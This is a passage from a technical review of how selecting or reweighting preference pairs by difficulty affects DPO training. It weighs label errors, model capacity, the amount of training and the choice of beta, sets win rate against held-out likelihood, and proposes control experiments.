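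Their examples from the middle of the range support this. Around the 60th percentile of difficulty for Mistral, the labels were correct but the tasks required special skills. One task was to add 62,944,725 and 438,869,736,559,012, and another was to translate from Japanese into Filipino.

Label errors are a serious alternative explanation for the high loss on the hardest pairs. In one of the three hardest, the prompt asked for punctuation to be added to a short text. The chosen response did so and then rambled about the scenery of the Inside Passage, while the rejected one gave only the punctuated text. In another, the chosen response was a gushing, childlike speech about the World Cup and the rejected one was a plain "Yes". In the easiest pairs, such gushing responses were the rejected ones, so a model that had learned to avoid them would have a high loss on pairs where they were chosen.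 Gao and colleagues describe the hardest pairs as probably mislabelled, unlike the rest of the data, or complex.

They tested the error explanation by reversing the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs. Performance still declined, so they concluded that label noise was not the main cause. But reversing all of these labels could help only if most of them were wrong. If 30% were wrong, reversing them all would leave 70% wrong, and the wrong labels among these pairs would rise from 12% to 28% of the whole dataset.

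Reversing only the UltraFeedback labels that a separate reward model identified as wrong gives better evidence. This raised DPO's length-controlled score only from 15.1 to 15.4 for Mistral and from 18.2 to 19.1 for Llama. Errors that this reward model can detect therefore explain little of the 12-point and 7-point gains from selection. It may miss other errors, particularly if it shares the original judge's bias toward long or enthusiastic answers.

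Developers could test the two explanations on pairs that are hard for the 3-billion-parameter model but easy for the 14-billion one. If capacity is the problem, adding those pairs should harm the small model and help the large one. If their labels are wrong, adding them should harm both. Developers could then have several people relabel the pairs that are hard for every model. They could compare training on the original labels, on the corrected labels and without those pairs, using the same number of updates each time.

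Capacity also affects how to weight correctly labeled pairs. If a policy cannot satisfy every preference, as in the example by Gopalan and colleagues, dropping the hard pairs helps it satisfy the easy preferences at the expense of the hard ones. This is one possible explanation for the lower GSM8K scores.

### One measure and two opposite selections

Gao and colleagues rank pairs by nearly the same quantity as Qi and colleagues. The held-out loss, −log sigma(beta h), falls as the reward margin rises, so ranking by loss gives the reverse order of ranking by margin. Gao and colleagues keep the half of the pairs with the highest margins, while Qi and colleagues keep the tenth with the lowest, yet both report better results than training on all the data.

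Gao and colleagues compute the margins with the model they intend to train, after training it on the other half of the same dataset. A low margin then means that the model did not learn to predict the label from that half. Qi and colleagues use an outside model already trained on other preference data. In their case, a low margin may mark a mistake or a preference missing from the earlier data, which could be valuable to a new model. Gao and colleagues found that the source matters to some extent, since a 7-billion-parameter model gained less from a 3-billion-parameter model's ranking than from its own.

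Qi and colleagues tested the rival method using 10% of the data. It scored the same as random selection on SHP and worse on the other three datasets. But Gao and colleagues recommend using 50% for UltraFeedback and warn that a very small share restricts training to the simplest pairs. Qi and colleagues also describe the method as choosing pairs with large policy margins and low reward-model uncertainty, whereas Gao and colleagues' version uses only the held-out loss. The comparison shows that the easiest tenth is a poor training set, which is consistent with both groups' positions.

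Training on only the hardest pairs may be no better than training on all of them. On SHP, reward models trained on the lowest-margin 5% of pairs scored only 62.8% on RewardBench, compared with 70.6% for the lowest 10% and 70.1% for all pairs. Without a random 5% sample for comparison, the drop may come from bad labels or from too little data.

If both extremes are harmful, the useful pairs may lie between them. Beta-DPO's filter is based on a similar assumption, since it favours margins near the average. Researchers could test this by sorting one dataset by signed margin, cutting it into ten equal bands, and training the same model on each band for the same number of steps. Repeating the test with margins from an outside model, and again with margins from the model's own held-out runs, would show whether the source of the ranking explains the conflict.

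Definitions of difficulty also change when findings are applied in new fields. *Learning More from Less* (2026), a study of chart understanding, cites Gao and colleagues. Each of its pairs involves an original chart and an altered copy, and it removes the pairs whose two images look most alike. This may be sensible for charts, but visual similarity is neither a held-out loss nor a reward margin, so the earlier results provide little evidence about it.

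### How far the model moves

Selecting or reweighting pairs also changes how much the model trains. A tenth of the data gives a tenth as many updates per epoch, and training longer can make a DPO model worse. In Qi and colleagues' Skywork experiment, the model trained on a random tenth of the data scored 19.60, while the one trained on the full dataset scored 18.13. Choosing the lowest-margin pairs instead added about 1 point, so more than half of the 2.4-point gain over full training came from using less data.

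*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares random with active selection of pairs in online DPO, across several models, datasets, judges and random seeds, and concludes that random selection is hard to beat. Tests of any selection method should therefore include, at minimum, a random subset of the same size as a control.

Gao and colleagues addressed the concern more directly by raising and lowering the learning rate. Neither change prevented or delayed the decline once hard pairs entered training. This is good evidence that step size alone does not explain their result, although they tested only one model and one dataset.

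A subtler problem is that reweighting can change the effective beta. FocalPO weights a label and its reverse differently, so it moves the optimum when labels conflict. For a true preference probability of 0.75 and a beta of 0.01, the best policies are as follows.

| Method | Predicted probability | Best margin |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.75 | 110 nats |
| FocalPO, g = 0.05 | 0.77 | 122 nats |
| Opposite emphasis | 0.65 | 62 nats |

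For this preference, FocalPO acts like DPO with a beta about 10% smaller, and the opposite emphasis acts like DPO with a beta about 80% larger. The experiment therefore varied both the emphasis and the strength of regularisation. Tuning beta separately for each version would remove some of the difference in regularisation.

A shuffled control would test whether the improvement comes from weighting pairs by difficulty. It computes the multipliers in each batch as usual, then assigns them to pairs at random, with no gradient passing through them. This keeps the same multipliers in the batch but removes their dependence on difficulty. If the shuffled version performs as well as the original, the improvement did not come from difficulty. Researchers should also compare the two versions at equal KL divergence, since pairs that agree with one another can move the policy further than pairs that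 conflict.

### Win rate and likelihood

DPO's weights are the right ones for predicting preference labels, but nearly all these studies judge methods by win rate, which is how often a language model prefers the trained model's answers. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* found that label prediction and win rate can diverge when it trained Pythia-2.8B and had GPT-4 judge 500 responses. At first, the win rate rose together with the share of pairs in which the chosen response was more probable. Later, that share kept rising and the loss on test pairs kept decreasing, but the win rate fell.

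The same study varied the reference model's weight in the loss across nine settings, from zero to twice the normal weight. The two measures moved together when the reference model's influence was strong and the policy stayed close to it. The paper suggests that pushing margins further damages the writing ability the model acquired in pretraining.

A weighting can therefore raise the win rate without helping the model learn preferences, for example by stopping the model before this damage begins. It can also help the model learn preferences better but lower the win rate. On Mistral, Selective DPO nearly doubled the length-controlled win rate but halved the GSM8K score, so an evaluation using only one of these measures would have led to a very different conclusion about the value of hard pairs.

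Win rates also vary with the evaluation, so gains are comparable only within a study. For Llama-3-8B trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, Gao and colleagues list a length-controlled score of 18.2 and Pang and colleagues list 9.4, although both drew on the SimPO project for their baselines.

Held-out likelihood also has a weakness, because it penalises a method for failing to predict wrong labels. A decisive comparison would use test pairs with many human labels each, so that the true preference frequencies are known, and would train each weighting over a range of betas. Plotting held-out loss and win rate against KL divergence would show whether a method learns preferences better or only turns the same preferences into better answers. Adding tasks with checkable solutions, such as mathematics, would show what the model loses when training gives little weight to hard pairs.
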